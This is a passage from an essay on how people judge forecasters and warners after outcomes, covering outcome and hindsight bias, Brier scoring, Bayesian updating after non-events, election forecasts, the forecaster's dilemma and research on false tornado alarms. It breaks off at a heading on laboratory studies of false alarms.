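In this experiment, students punished bad luck about as often as they rewarded good luck, even when the losing classmate had reasoned better. Some of the classmates had first drawn a card from the mystery deck. A red card was a reason to stay with that deck and a black card was a reason to leave. All of them left, which was the right choice only for those who had drawn black. Students still became less willing to trust the losers and more willing to trust the winners. However, 67 of the 111 students did not change their answer at all, so a large minority showed outcome bias.

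Professionals show outcome bias too. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* describes a Brigham Young University study of more than 23,000 professional basketball games. Coaches were more likely to change their starting players after a loss than after a win, even when a point or two had decided the game. They also reacted to expected losses, such as a ten-point defeat by a team that was ten points stronger.

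#### Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary

A flood warning before a dry weekend is quite different from an operation that kills the patient. The patient's death was unlikely, whereas after a warning of a 10% chance of flooding, the likely result is no flood. Everyone is glad of that, but the trouble the warning caused may look bad.

Another of Baron and Hershey's cases is a better match. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false positive in 20% of healthy women. Even a positive result would raise the probability only to about 17%, so the X-ray cannot change what they do. Since it also has costs and dangers, the physician is right to skip it.

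On a scale from 30 to −30, 41 students rated skipping the X-ray −9.3 when the woman turned out to have cancer and −1.0 when she did not. People might likewise judge a sceptic who advises against sandbags more favourably if the river stays low. But Baron and Hershey found almost no difference when they repeated the X-ray case with 29 other students.

The students were much kinder to physicians who ordered the X-ray. When it came back negative and the woman was healthy, they rated the decision 16.8, so they did not resent an unnecessary precaution, even one that could never have helped. An X-ray for one patient costs far less than evacuating a town, and the students may not have realized that the X-ray was useless. Still, their ratings fit Grace's fears less well than Sandman's view that people forgive those who err on the side of caution.

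### Remembering what one would have said

The people in these experiments knew the odds, but a resident who looks back on a warning has to remember or reconstruct them, and hindsight bias can distort both the memory and the reconstruction. The standard experiments on hindsight bias are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. A second group read the same passage with an added sentence saying that the British had won. Asked how probable a British victory had been in light of the passage, they gave an average of 57.2%. A third group, told that the Gurkas had won, gave a Gurka victory an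 average probability of 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who were not told the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and both true and false endings. In every one, the group told an ending rated it as more probable than the group told none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

This need not be an error, since an ending can teach people something about a situation. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment in which he told students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and it gained 8.7 points. Students who knew the ending could not set it aside, whether they were answering for themselves or guessing how others had answered.

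These students were imagining what they would have said. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth later tested how people remembered predictions they had actually made. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. In the same way, a resident who privately put the flood at 10% on Thursday could recall on Monday having thought it hardly possible. The hydrologist would then look like an alarmist to someone who had agreed with the forecast.

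Fischhoff found that learning an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and that the effect was weaker for endings that had seemed likely. If the odds of a dry street are nine to one, doubling them makes eighteen to one, and the remembered chance of a flood falls from 10% to about 5%. After a flood, the largest effect Fischhoff measured, a factor of 3.5, would raise the remembered chance from 10% to 28%. This is a rough calculation, because the dry street starts at 90% and none of his students' averages for an ending went above 44% before they knew what had happened. But it suggests that hindsight bias does more harm to a forecaster who said 10% if the disaster happens than if it doesn't.

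Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find the effect, and the 2025 study concluded that the original had low replicability. The evidence for outcome bias in the heart case is now firmer than the evidence for Fischhoff's experiment.

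### Naming the winner

People can check how far off a forecast was, which they can't do with a decision. Forecasters prefer to grade forecasts by the size of the error, as Brier did. In 2025, Jay Naborn and Jonathan Bogard published fifteen studies showing that most other people grade them differently.

In one study, 164 participants read about two pundits before an election. The first predicted that Smith would win by 9 points, and the second predicted that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by only 4, but participants thought the first, who had named the winner, was the better forecaster. Naborn and Bogard call this the pick-the-winner-picker heuristic.

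The researchers asked 443 other participants to judge fans' forecasts of a basketball game. Some judged forecasts of the final score, and others judged forecasts of the halftime score, when leading matters less. The halftime group cared less about which fan had named the leading team. People seem to weigh the winner and the margin separately, and to give more weight to whichever matters more in the situation.

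In one study, researchers tried to make the accuracy of election forecasts depend on luck rather than skill. Participants read that, two weeks before the election, there was a 60% chance of rain on election day in an area full of people who supported one candidate, Winters, and that many of them would stay home if it rained. One forecaster had predicted that Winters would win by 9 points, and another that the opponent, Lester, would win by 1. No rain fell, and Winters won by 2. Participants still preferred the forecaster who had picked Winters, although the weather had probably decided the election.

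A commenter on a statistics blog objected that this does not prove Naborn and Bogard's claim. Participants did not learn whether either forecaster had taken the rain into account, so the one who named Winters might have been skilful, having studied the weather more carefully than the rest. The commenter also doubted that the general habit is a mistake. The winner of an election takes office whatever the margin, so someone who mainly wants to know who will win can reasonably ask who got that right. On this view, researchers who call the habit a heuristic, and its opposite "error-minimizing", assume through their choice of words that the habit is a mistake.

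The criticism of the rain study seems right, but the broader objection does not distinguish what people want to know from what would help them choose a forecaster next time. Even someone who cares only about winners should want the forecaster who is more likely to name the next one. Naborn and Bogard tested this on real forecasts of professional American football games. Forecasters who had named the winner were about 4% less likely to name the winner of the next game than those who had come closer on the margin. Preferring forecasters who named the winner is therefore a small mistake in that setting.

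Judging forecasters by the outcome does more harm when people can't see how close the other outcome came. After an election, anyone can see that the losing candidate nearly won. After a flood warning with no flood, a river gauge may show how high the water rose. But for many dangers, including most of those that people fear from AI, there is no generally accepted measure of how close the disaster came. Even people who would take that into account can then judge the forecaster only by whether the disaster happened.

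#### Being exactly right

Across 16 studies in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) found that people care most about the difference between being right and being slightly wrong, and progressively less about each further increase in error. Satisfaction with predictions followed the same pattern, according to *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. People also preferred forecasts that had the best chance of being exactly right, even if this meant larger errors on average.

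Dietvorst studied predictions of single numbers, such as a temperature of 66 degrees. If people grade probabilities in the same way, an honest warner is in trouble. The Brier score makes large gaps cost much more than small ones, because it squares them. Suppose that an audience uses the plain gap instead. A forecaster who says q about an event whose true chance is p then has an average penalty of

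p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

Whenever p is below one half, this average penalty grows with q, so a forecaster does best by saying 0%. For a flood with a true chance of 10%, a hydrologist who honestly says 10% has an average penalty of 0.18, while a sceptic who always says 0% has one of 0.10. If each additional unit of error matters less than the last, as Dietvorst found, the sceptic's advantage is larger still. Under the Brier score, a long enough record would put the hydrologist ahead, but here the sceptic stays ahead however long the record becomes.

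### The wrong side of maybe

People often treat a probability as a yes or a no. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this error the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy. If a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, people conclude that the forecaster was wrong because 70% is above 50%, even though the forecast gave dry weather a 30% chance.

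Their example is the American Supreme Court's 2012 decision on President Obama's health care law. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on events, had put the chance that the court would strike down the law at about 75%. When the court upheld it, David Leonhardt of the *New York Times*, who understood statistics well, said the market had been wrong.

A person on the wrong side of maybe has misread the 70% as a promise of rain, whereas a person with outcome bias may understand the 70% and still be disappointed in the forecaster. *Outcome orientation* (2014) argues that medicine is harmed by a closely related misconception, in which people treat a probability as a statement about what will happen in the single case before them. The education researcher Clifford Konold had earlier found this misconception to be common among students. It feels natural in medicine because a patient is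 an individual and a statistic describes a group, but it is as mistaken for a patient as for a throw of the dice.

### Election forecasts

Elections are the best-known test outside the laboratory, because forecasters publish probabilities beforehand, millions of people read them, and the result is clear. The statistician Nate Silver, founder of FiveThirtyEight, became famous in 2012 when the candidate he favoured won in all fifty states. Much of the praise, like the later blame, rested on the mistake of judging his forecasts by the result. Some of those states were close, and in Florida his probabilities were almost even. A forecaster who gives several states a chance of 60% or 70% should expect some to go the other way, so his perfect record was partly luck.

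In 2016 Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of beating Donald Trump, while other forecasters gave her up to 99%. Three days before the vote Ryan Grim of the *Huffington Post*, whose own site had Clinton at 98%, accused Silver of shifting the polls in Trump's favour. Trump won, and *Behavioral Scientist* reports that people then accused the poll analysts, Silver among them, of ignorance or bias. Within a week, critics had faulted the same forecast first for giving Trump too much of a chance and then for giving him too little.

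Behavioral Scientist attributes the criticism of Nate Silver's 2016 election forecast to outcome bias. Silver gave Trump a nearly 30% chance of winning, and Trump's victory did not show that this figure was wrong. There was also reason to rate Silver above the other forecasters regardless of who won. He assumed that if the polls were wrong in one state, they would probably be wrong in the same direction in similar states. A forecaster who treats these errors as independent will expect them to cancel out and be far too sure of the favourite.

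The defence works for Silver but not for everybody whom the public blamed. Brier scores show how different the forecasts were.

| Forecast for 2016 | Chance given to Clinton | Brier score after Trump's win |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of Trump | 0% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 |
| Silver | 71.4% | 0.51 |
| Most confident forecasters | 99% | 0.98 |

Silver gave Trump about 29 times as high a chance of winning as forecasters who put it at 1%. Trump's victory is therefore a strong reason to trust those forecasters less. One of them, the Princeton neuroscientist Sam Wang, accepted this and ate a cricket on CNN to keep a pre-election promise. A public that judged well would have lost confidence in Wang's method and trusted Silver's more by comparison. People who looked only at which candidate each forecaster had favoured put the two men in the same group. The table also shows the limit of judging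 by one event, because anyone who was certain Trump would win gets the best score, whatever their reasons.

Silver's supporters could point to FiveThirtyEight's longer record. In 2019 it compared its past forecasts in politics and sport with the results and reported that the forecasts were well calibrated. That is much better evidence than the result of one election, but weaker than the number of races suggests. Polls in the same year tend to miss in the same direction, so fifty state results may amount to only a few separate tests. A good record over many races also does not prove that 71.4% was the right figure for one presidential election.

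#### An even forecast

In 2024, Silver's final forecast gave Trump and Kamala Harris almost exactly even chances, as did the one from FiveThirtyEight, which he no longer ran. Trump won all seven swing states. Some readers complained that an even forecast gave them no information and that the forecasters had protected themselves from ever being wrong.

People who make this complaint confuse an uncertain result with a close one. Shortly before the vote, G. Elliott Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, wrote that an ordinary polling error could give either candidate a decisive win. An even forecast was also informative to anyone who had been sure who would win. And it could have been wrong, since if the polls had contained enough information to make Trump a 90% favourite, forecasters who said 50% would have missed it.

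Meanwhile, gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket had put Trump's chance at around 60%, and the market's supporters celebrated his win as proof that markets beat polls. But the win was only 1.2 times as probable under a 60% forecast as under a 50% one, so it was hardly any evidence for that claim. If Harris had won, the same people would presumably have had to explain why the market had favored Trump.

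### Warnings below fifty per cent

Election forecasters get into trouble when the candidate they favoured loses. But a listener who turns probabilities into yes or no should hear the hydrologist's 10% as "no flood", and so think the hydrologist was right after a dry weekend and wrong after a flood. If the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy were the only thing at work, people who warned of unlikely disasters would not be blamed when those disasters didn't happen. Mueller's joke about the alarmists who will call themselves "90 percent right" assumes an audience that hears probabilities this way.

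Grace's fear requires people to hear the 10% as "yes", which is plausible if they pay attention to the act of warning and not to the number. A message on every phone in the main street feels like a prediction of a flood, whatever figure it contains. Collins and Mandel's argument that people hear a recommendation inside a forecast is consistent with this. A public letter in which scientists mention extinction may likewise sound like a prediction of extinction, even if each signer has a small probability in mind.

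The X-ray ratings give reason to doubt that the blame would be severe, and the card game gives reason to doubt that most people would assign any. But neither involved a public warning about a danger listeners had never seen, from someone many of them had never heard of. Caviola and colleagues found that people hold back because they expect blame, but this doesn't show how much blame they would actually receive. Residents might also interpret the same warning differently depending on whether it floods. If Monday is dry, they might remember the message on their phones and think the hydrologist had predicted a flood. After a flood, they might remember the 10% and ask why the hydrologist had played it down.

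## How much should a non-event lower trust?

A resident who trusts the hydrologist a little less after a dry weekend may be judging fairly. Outcome bias is only the part of the drop in trust that the evidence doesn't justify, so anyone who accuses the public of bias needs to know how large a fair drop would be.

In most of the cases that Baron and Hershey gave their students, a bad outcome should not have lowered trust in the decision-maker at all, because the students knew everything the decision-maker had known. Outside a laboratory, people usually know much less, so a bad outcome can be some evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. They think outcomes deserve most weight when people have little other information, especially if decision-makers have a motive to mislead them about what they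 knew.

Outcomes are also fair evidence about similar future cases. With the deck of unknown cards, how much a person should learn from one card depends on what they have already seen. Someone who starts out thinking every proportion of red cards is equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance that the next card is red from 50% to 67% after drawing one red card. If they had already seen fifty red and fifty black cards, the same draw should raise it only to about 50.5%.

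### One quiet decade

Suppose a volcanologist says a dormant volcano has a 10% chance of erupting within ten years, and a sceptic says 0.1%. A judge initially gives each a 50% chance of being right. Ten years pass without an eruption.

Bayes' rule tells the judge to weigh each claim by how probable it made what then happened. A quiet decade had a 90% chance if the volcanologist was right and a 99.9% chance if the sceptic was right. The judge's trust in the volcanologist, meaning the probability that the volcanologist's figure is the correct one of the two, becomes

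(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.474.

Trust in the warning falls from 50% to about 47% after a quiet decade. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, a single quiet year lowers trust only to about 49.7%. Almost everybody expected a quiet year, so it is weak evidence against the warning.

How much trust should drop depends heavily on how confident the warning was. In this table, the judge always starts at 50% and the sceptic always says 0.1%.

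| Warner's stated probability | Trust after one non-event | Trust after ten independent non-events | Trust after one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 47.7% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 26.0% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 9.1% | almost 0 | 99.9% |

A warner who said 90% should lose most of the judge's trust after one non-event, and one who claimed certainty, as Morgenthau came close to doing about nuclear war, should lose all of it. Mueller is therefore right to hold those old predictions against the people who made them. He is also right that a warner who said 10% shouldn't claim to be "90 percent right" after a quiet decade, because the judge's trust should still fall. But it should fall by less than three points.

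A judge who started at 50% trust and cut it much further would be inconsistent. Averaging the two claims, the judge gives an eruption about a 5% chance. If the judge plans to cut trust to 20% after a quiet decade and raise it to 100% after an eruption, the judge's expected trust at the end of the decade is about 24%. A judge who expects that should trust the volcanologist less than 50% from the start.

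A judge's initial trust matters more than the quiet decade. A judge who begins with 10% trust in the volcanologist ends the decade at about 9%. Mueller's long list of failed prophecies is best read as an argument for low initial trust. A reader who accepts it has little reason to change their mind about AI warnings after a quiet decade, since they already had nearly all of their doubt at the start.

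### Many warnings

Suppose the volcanologist now warns of a 10% chance of eruption at each of ten unrelated volcanoes, and none erupts. The chance of this was about 35% if the warnings were sound and 99% if the sceptic was right each time. Trust falls to about 26%, a large but justified drop.

Another way to judge the record is to ask how many warnings in a row would have to pass without an eruption before the result became surprising, if the volcanologist's figures were right. Statisticians often use a 5% cut-off. The chance that n independent 10% warnings all pass without an eruption is 0.9 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at 29 warnings (4.7%, compared with 5.2% for 28). This answers Grace's worry that low probabilities could excuse any number of false alarms. They can excuse many, but a long enough run gives people good reason to stop trusting the warnings.

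Several warnings about the same event should count as one, though. If ten volcanologists each give the same volcano a 10% chance of erupting within a decade, a decade without an eruption is one non-event, not ten, and trust in each of them should fall to 47%, not 26%. A newspaper reader who remembers ten alarming headlines about the volcano may well count ten failures.

The same volcanologist may renew the warning every January, each time giving a 10% chance of an eruption within the next ten years. Ten such warnings cover only nineteen different years. If the warnings are sound and the risk is steady, the chance of nineteen quiet years is 82%, so the ten warnings count as about two independent ones. If all nineteen years are quiet, trust falls to about 45%.

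Events can also be linked without being identical. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, worked out how much linked results can teach about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose there are N results from one election and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The uncertainty that remains about the forecaster's accuracy is then proportional to

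(1 − ρ)/N + ρ.

Adding results shrinks (1 − ρ)/N but doesn't change ρ, so N results with correlation ρ carry only as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten results are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two. A volcanologist who warned about ten neighbouring volcanoes that tend to erupt together has therefore made the equivalent of far fewer than ten independent claims.

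If ten experts' failed warnings count as only one failure because they were all about the same danger, the experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be, especially if they all relied on the same data.

### Judging only after disasters

The calculations so far assume that the judge remembers every warning. But people tend to look back at forecasts when something dramatic has happened, which distorts their judgment.

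In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor a forecaster who exaggerates. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as the forecast. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, which is two and a half times the typical spread of the outcomes. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster was off by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

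The forecaster's dilemma is the choice between being honest and looking good. Suppose a river town has a 10% chance of flooding each weekend. An honest hydrologist forecasts 10% every time, and an alarmist forecasts 90%. If the town checks forecasts only after floods, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.01 and the hydrologist's is 0.81, where lower is better. If it checks every forecast over ten weekends with one flood, the alarmist averages 0.73 and the hydrologist 0.09.

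After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it and paid little attention to how often those economists had predicted crises that never came. Italy, by contrast, prosecuted experts who had not raised the alarm before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, but the supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Experts have a strong incentive to exaggerate if they can be imprisoned for staying silent but face no penalty for a false alarm.

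Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. When they counted only the worst tenth or so of quarters, the best of four statistical models at predicting growth lost to the simplest one. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed, absurdly, better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter. But in the simulations, the honest forecaster still won when the predictable part of the outcome was large, even if the judge looked only at extremes. The dilemma is worst for events that nobody can predict well, which include many disasters.

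Grace fears that public blame will make experts too reluctant to give warnings, but if the public forgot non-events, experts would warn too readily. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy 2023) describes a doomsayer who predicts a crisis every year, suffers no penalty in the good years, and gets television interviews and book sales if the crisis comes.

Tichy gives the example of a supermarket where, on any given day, some items don't sell at all. Every forecast above zero for those items will look too optimistic, however good the forecasts were. Non-events have the same effect on warnings. A forecast that gave the volcano a chance between 0% and 100% will look too alarmist after a quiet decade and too relaxed after an eruption.

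Tichy's remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, which is the ordinary test of calibration. This requires a list of the warnings, made before the outcomes are known, that includes the dull ones nobody reported.

A current dispute over weather forecasting shows that experts, too, can judge forecasts only by the extreme events that happened. In 2026 a team led by Zhang reported that AI weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and concluded that such models perform poorly in conditions absent from their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even an ideal forecast of the average will fall short on the days that turn out to be extreme. They scored every case, including predicted records that never occurred. Scored this way, four AI systems beat a leading physics-based system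 on record heat and cold at nearly every forecast length. These systems were also of a newer type that gives probabilities, so the scoring method explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Deadlines that have not arrived

A volcano could erupt on any day of a given decade, whereas an election has a fixed date. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes an error people make when they judge forecasts of events that have no set date too soon.

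In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next thirty years. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there. The areas that have stayed quiet can't yet count as non-events, because their forecasts run until 2038. Before a forecast period ends, the only settled forecasts are those whose events have already happened, so anyone who judges the probabilities now by the settled forecasts will think they were too low.

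Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. Even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low until every deadline had passed. The same error appears in real data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of 2,018 questions settled by August 2024, only 35 had later deadlines. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the share of events that happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

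This bias makes warners look better than they are, because early disasters count in their favour while open warnings are not counted. Their critics can make the opposite mistake by treating every warning that has not yet come true as a false alarm. Lehmann's rule prevents both errors by having the judge leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened.

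Waiting until 2038 doesn't much help people who need to decide now, so Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year. A judge could then update after every quiet year. The figure of 49.7% after one quiet year was calculated by spreading the volcanologist's 10% risk evenly across the years. If the volcanologist had put the whole 10% into the last five years, the first quiet year should leave trust at 50%, while a quiet ninth year would matter more.

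### How long a fair test takes

A judge who avoids all these errors may still have to wait a very long time to learn whether a forecaster is skilled. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many presidential elections it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had done over four elections, would need 24 elections, or 96 years. One who is right 85% of the time would need 48 years, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years. Telling two good forecasters apart is harder still. If the true chance of a win were 89% in every election, someone who always said 89% would need 2,588 years to be reasonably sure of beating someone who always said 85%.

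The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has built election forecasts, called the claim that assessment is "decades to millennia away" an overstatement. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he argues that Grimmer and colleagues threw away information by counting only wins and losses. Forecasters also predict the margin, and models predicted it closely enough in the one-sided elections of the 1980s and 1990s to show that they beat a coin toss. He agrees that results can discredit a very bad forecast, such as a 99% chance for Clinton in 2016, but can't rank the reasonable ones.

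Gelman's reply is convincing for elections, but it helps less with disasters, because a volcano that doesn't erupt has no equivalent of a vote margin. Unless scientists agree on how to measure near misses, people judging a warning have only the yes-or-no result, which is the case Grimmer and colleagues analysed.

Small differences between modest probabilities are almost impossible to test. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for contests scored like Brier's. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, their average scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. If a hydrologist says 10% every weekend and a sceptic says 0%, their average scores should differ by only 0.01, so a hundred weekends would not be enough to make luck implausible. A forecaster who rightly says 10% would need to give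 about 400 independent warnings to have a 95% chance of scoring better than a rival who says 5%.

If precautions are worth taking at any risk above 1%, people should take them whether the true risk is 5% or 10%. They mainly need to know whether the risks a warner puts at 10% are really around 0.1%, which 29 independent warnings could settle reasonably well. That is easier than telling 5% from 10%, but most people who warn about catastrophes warn about only one or two, each with a deadline years away, so even this test may never be finished.

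### Whether the warner meant it

Bayes' rule tests the volcanologist's stated figure, which may differ from what they believe. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, identify one reason to overstate the risk. If an event can happen at any time before a deadline, a forecaster who predicted it gets credit as soon as it happens, while one who predicted quiet has to wait until the deadline. Because people generally prefer earlier rewards, forecasters gain by raising their figures. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 25% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and values an early score 1.5 times as much as a late one. By the formula Hoga and Lehmann derive for the Brier score, this forecaster does best by stating about 32%.

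Hoga and Lehmann compared two kinds of forecast made by 202 Metaculus forecasters. Events with a fixed date that were given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time, while events given the same chance that could come at any time before a deadline happened 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's two kinds of forecast. They blame impatience, but people may also honestly overestimate how soon things will change, and comparing forecasters with themselves would not rule this out. Either way, a listener has some reason to lower a stated probability for an event without a fixed date.

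Warners also have a reason to understate. Someone who privately gives the volcano a 90% chance of erupting could say 10% and still justify an evacuation plan, because 10% is far above the threshold at which a cheap plan is worthwhile. After a quiet decade, they would lose three points of trust instead of forty-one. Someone who privately believes 1% could also say 10% to justify the plan, and would lose the same three points. Mueller's complaint that modern alarmists are "cagey" is strongest here, because one non-event cannot show whether a 10% forecast was sincere.

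A record of warnings about many dangers would expose the habit, but someone who warns about only one danger can avoid building such a record. Suppose a volcanologist gave the same volcano a 10% chance of erupting in each decade, and it stayed quiet for fifty years. The volcanologist should still have about 37% of the judge's trust, because if the 10% figure was right, there was a 59% chance of fifty quiet years.

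## Do false weather alarms stop people responding?

American tornado forecasters usually learn within an hour how a warning turned out, while volcanologists may wait fifty years. The National Weather Service, the government agency that issues tornado warnings, records the result of each one, and about three in four are false alarms. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, the effect should show up in how people respond to tornado warnings. Researchers have looked for it in casualty records, telephone interviews, online surveys and games played for money, and they disagree about whether it exists and how large it is.

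### Why most tornado warnings are false alarms

A tornado warning covers a mapped area for a set time, often about 30 minutes. The Weather Service counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down inside that area before the time runs out. A warning still counts as a false alarm if the only tornado touches down just outside the area or after the warning expires. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of warnings over five years were false alarms by this definition.

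Households may experience more false alarms than the agency records, because a tornado's path is usually much narrower than the warned area. A family can take shelter and see no tornado even though the warning was officially correct.

The ratio also depends on how much evidence forecasters want before they warn. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, assume that one in ten of the storms that forecasters worry about will produce a tornado. Those storms tend to show stronger signs beforehand, but many harmless storms show the same signs. Suppose forecasters consider 1,000 storms, with skill in the middle of the range that Brooks and Correia estimate for 2008 to 2011. If they warn before 65 of the 100 tornadoes, the model implies they will also warn about 187 or so of the 900 harmless storms, so 74% of their 252 warnings will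 be false alarms.

Forecasters could wait for stronger evidence. If they warned before only 50 of the tornadoes, they would also warn about roughly 104 harmless storms. The false alarm ratio would fall seven points to 67%, but 15 more tornadoes would arrive without a warning.

The Weather Service seems to have made this trade in 2012. Tornadoes had killed hundreds of people in the spring of 2011, many of them in Joplin, Missouri, and critics called for fewer false alarms. The false alarm ratio then fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about in advance, from about two-thirds to about half. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, while their ability to recognize dangerous storms had not changed. Most of the lost warnings concerned the weakest tornadoes, which limits the harm. Even so, the change was worth making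 only if people respond better when fewer warnings are false.

### Casualties, interviews and surveys

The strongest evidence that false alarms stop people responding comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used regression to compare tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

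However, false alarms mattered about as much as how early the warning came. Simmons and Sutter therefore doubted that the Weather Service could save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or more false alarms to get fewer missed tornadoes. By their estimates, the 2012 change would have done about as much harm as good.

Casualty records don't show what the victims did. Some may never have heard the warning, and others may have had nowhere safe to go. Areas with many false alarms could also be more dangerous for reasons the regression did not control for.

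Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households in places that had just had a tornado or a warning. They covered 17 events and finished the calls for each within a month so that memories were fresh. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything in response. The researchers estimated that each additional ten points on the ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 18%, and the drop was larger for taking shelter than for looking up more information. Other things mattered more. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting about as much as a 38-point increase in the false alarm ratio.

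The researchers urged caution about their result, partly because only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. They had also called only landlines, and their sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 and matched each participant's postcode to their county's warnings over the previous five years. Neither the false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings was linked to whether people had taken protective action.

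Their test had little chance of detecting a modest effect. The average participant's county had received about 13 tornado warnings in the five years, and for about 30% of participants, every warning had been false. With only 13 warnings, chance alone can shift a county's false alarm ratio by nine or ten percentage points. The standard deviation between participants' counties was only about 15 points, so much of the difference between counties may have been noise.

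#### What people think the ratio is

Few people know how often the warnings are wrong. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, the false alarm ratio averaged about 87%, but participants guessed 39%, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual ratios. In the telephone interviews, nearly two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "never", although the official ratio in most of those counties was above 50%.

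The guesses seem to reflect how people feel about the forecasters. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers more thought there were fewer false alarms. The county's actual false alarm ratio made no significant difference to their guesses after controlling for trust and other factors.

In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken protective action. This may be because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and act on more warnings. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found the opposite, so the pattern may not be stable.

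#### Relief and blame

Participants in the surveys by Lim and colleagues said they would feel more relief and gratitude after a false tornado alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. Almost 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. About 44% expected to be more critical of it, so some evidently expected both. Although the false alarm was hypothetical, these answers fit Sandman's picture of a forgiving public.

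When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true because a storm weakened or changed direction. Another 35% were less forgiving and described a warning that should never have been issued, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied to them. About 2% denied that false alarms existed.

People who define a false alarm as a mistake blame someone before looking at the evidence. This is close to outcome bias, although the interviewers didn't ask how those people would judge a particular warning that was sound when forecasters issued it.

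### False alarms in the laboratory

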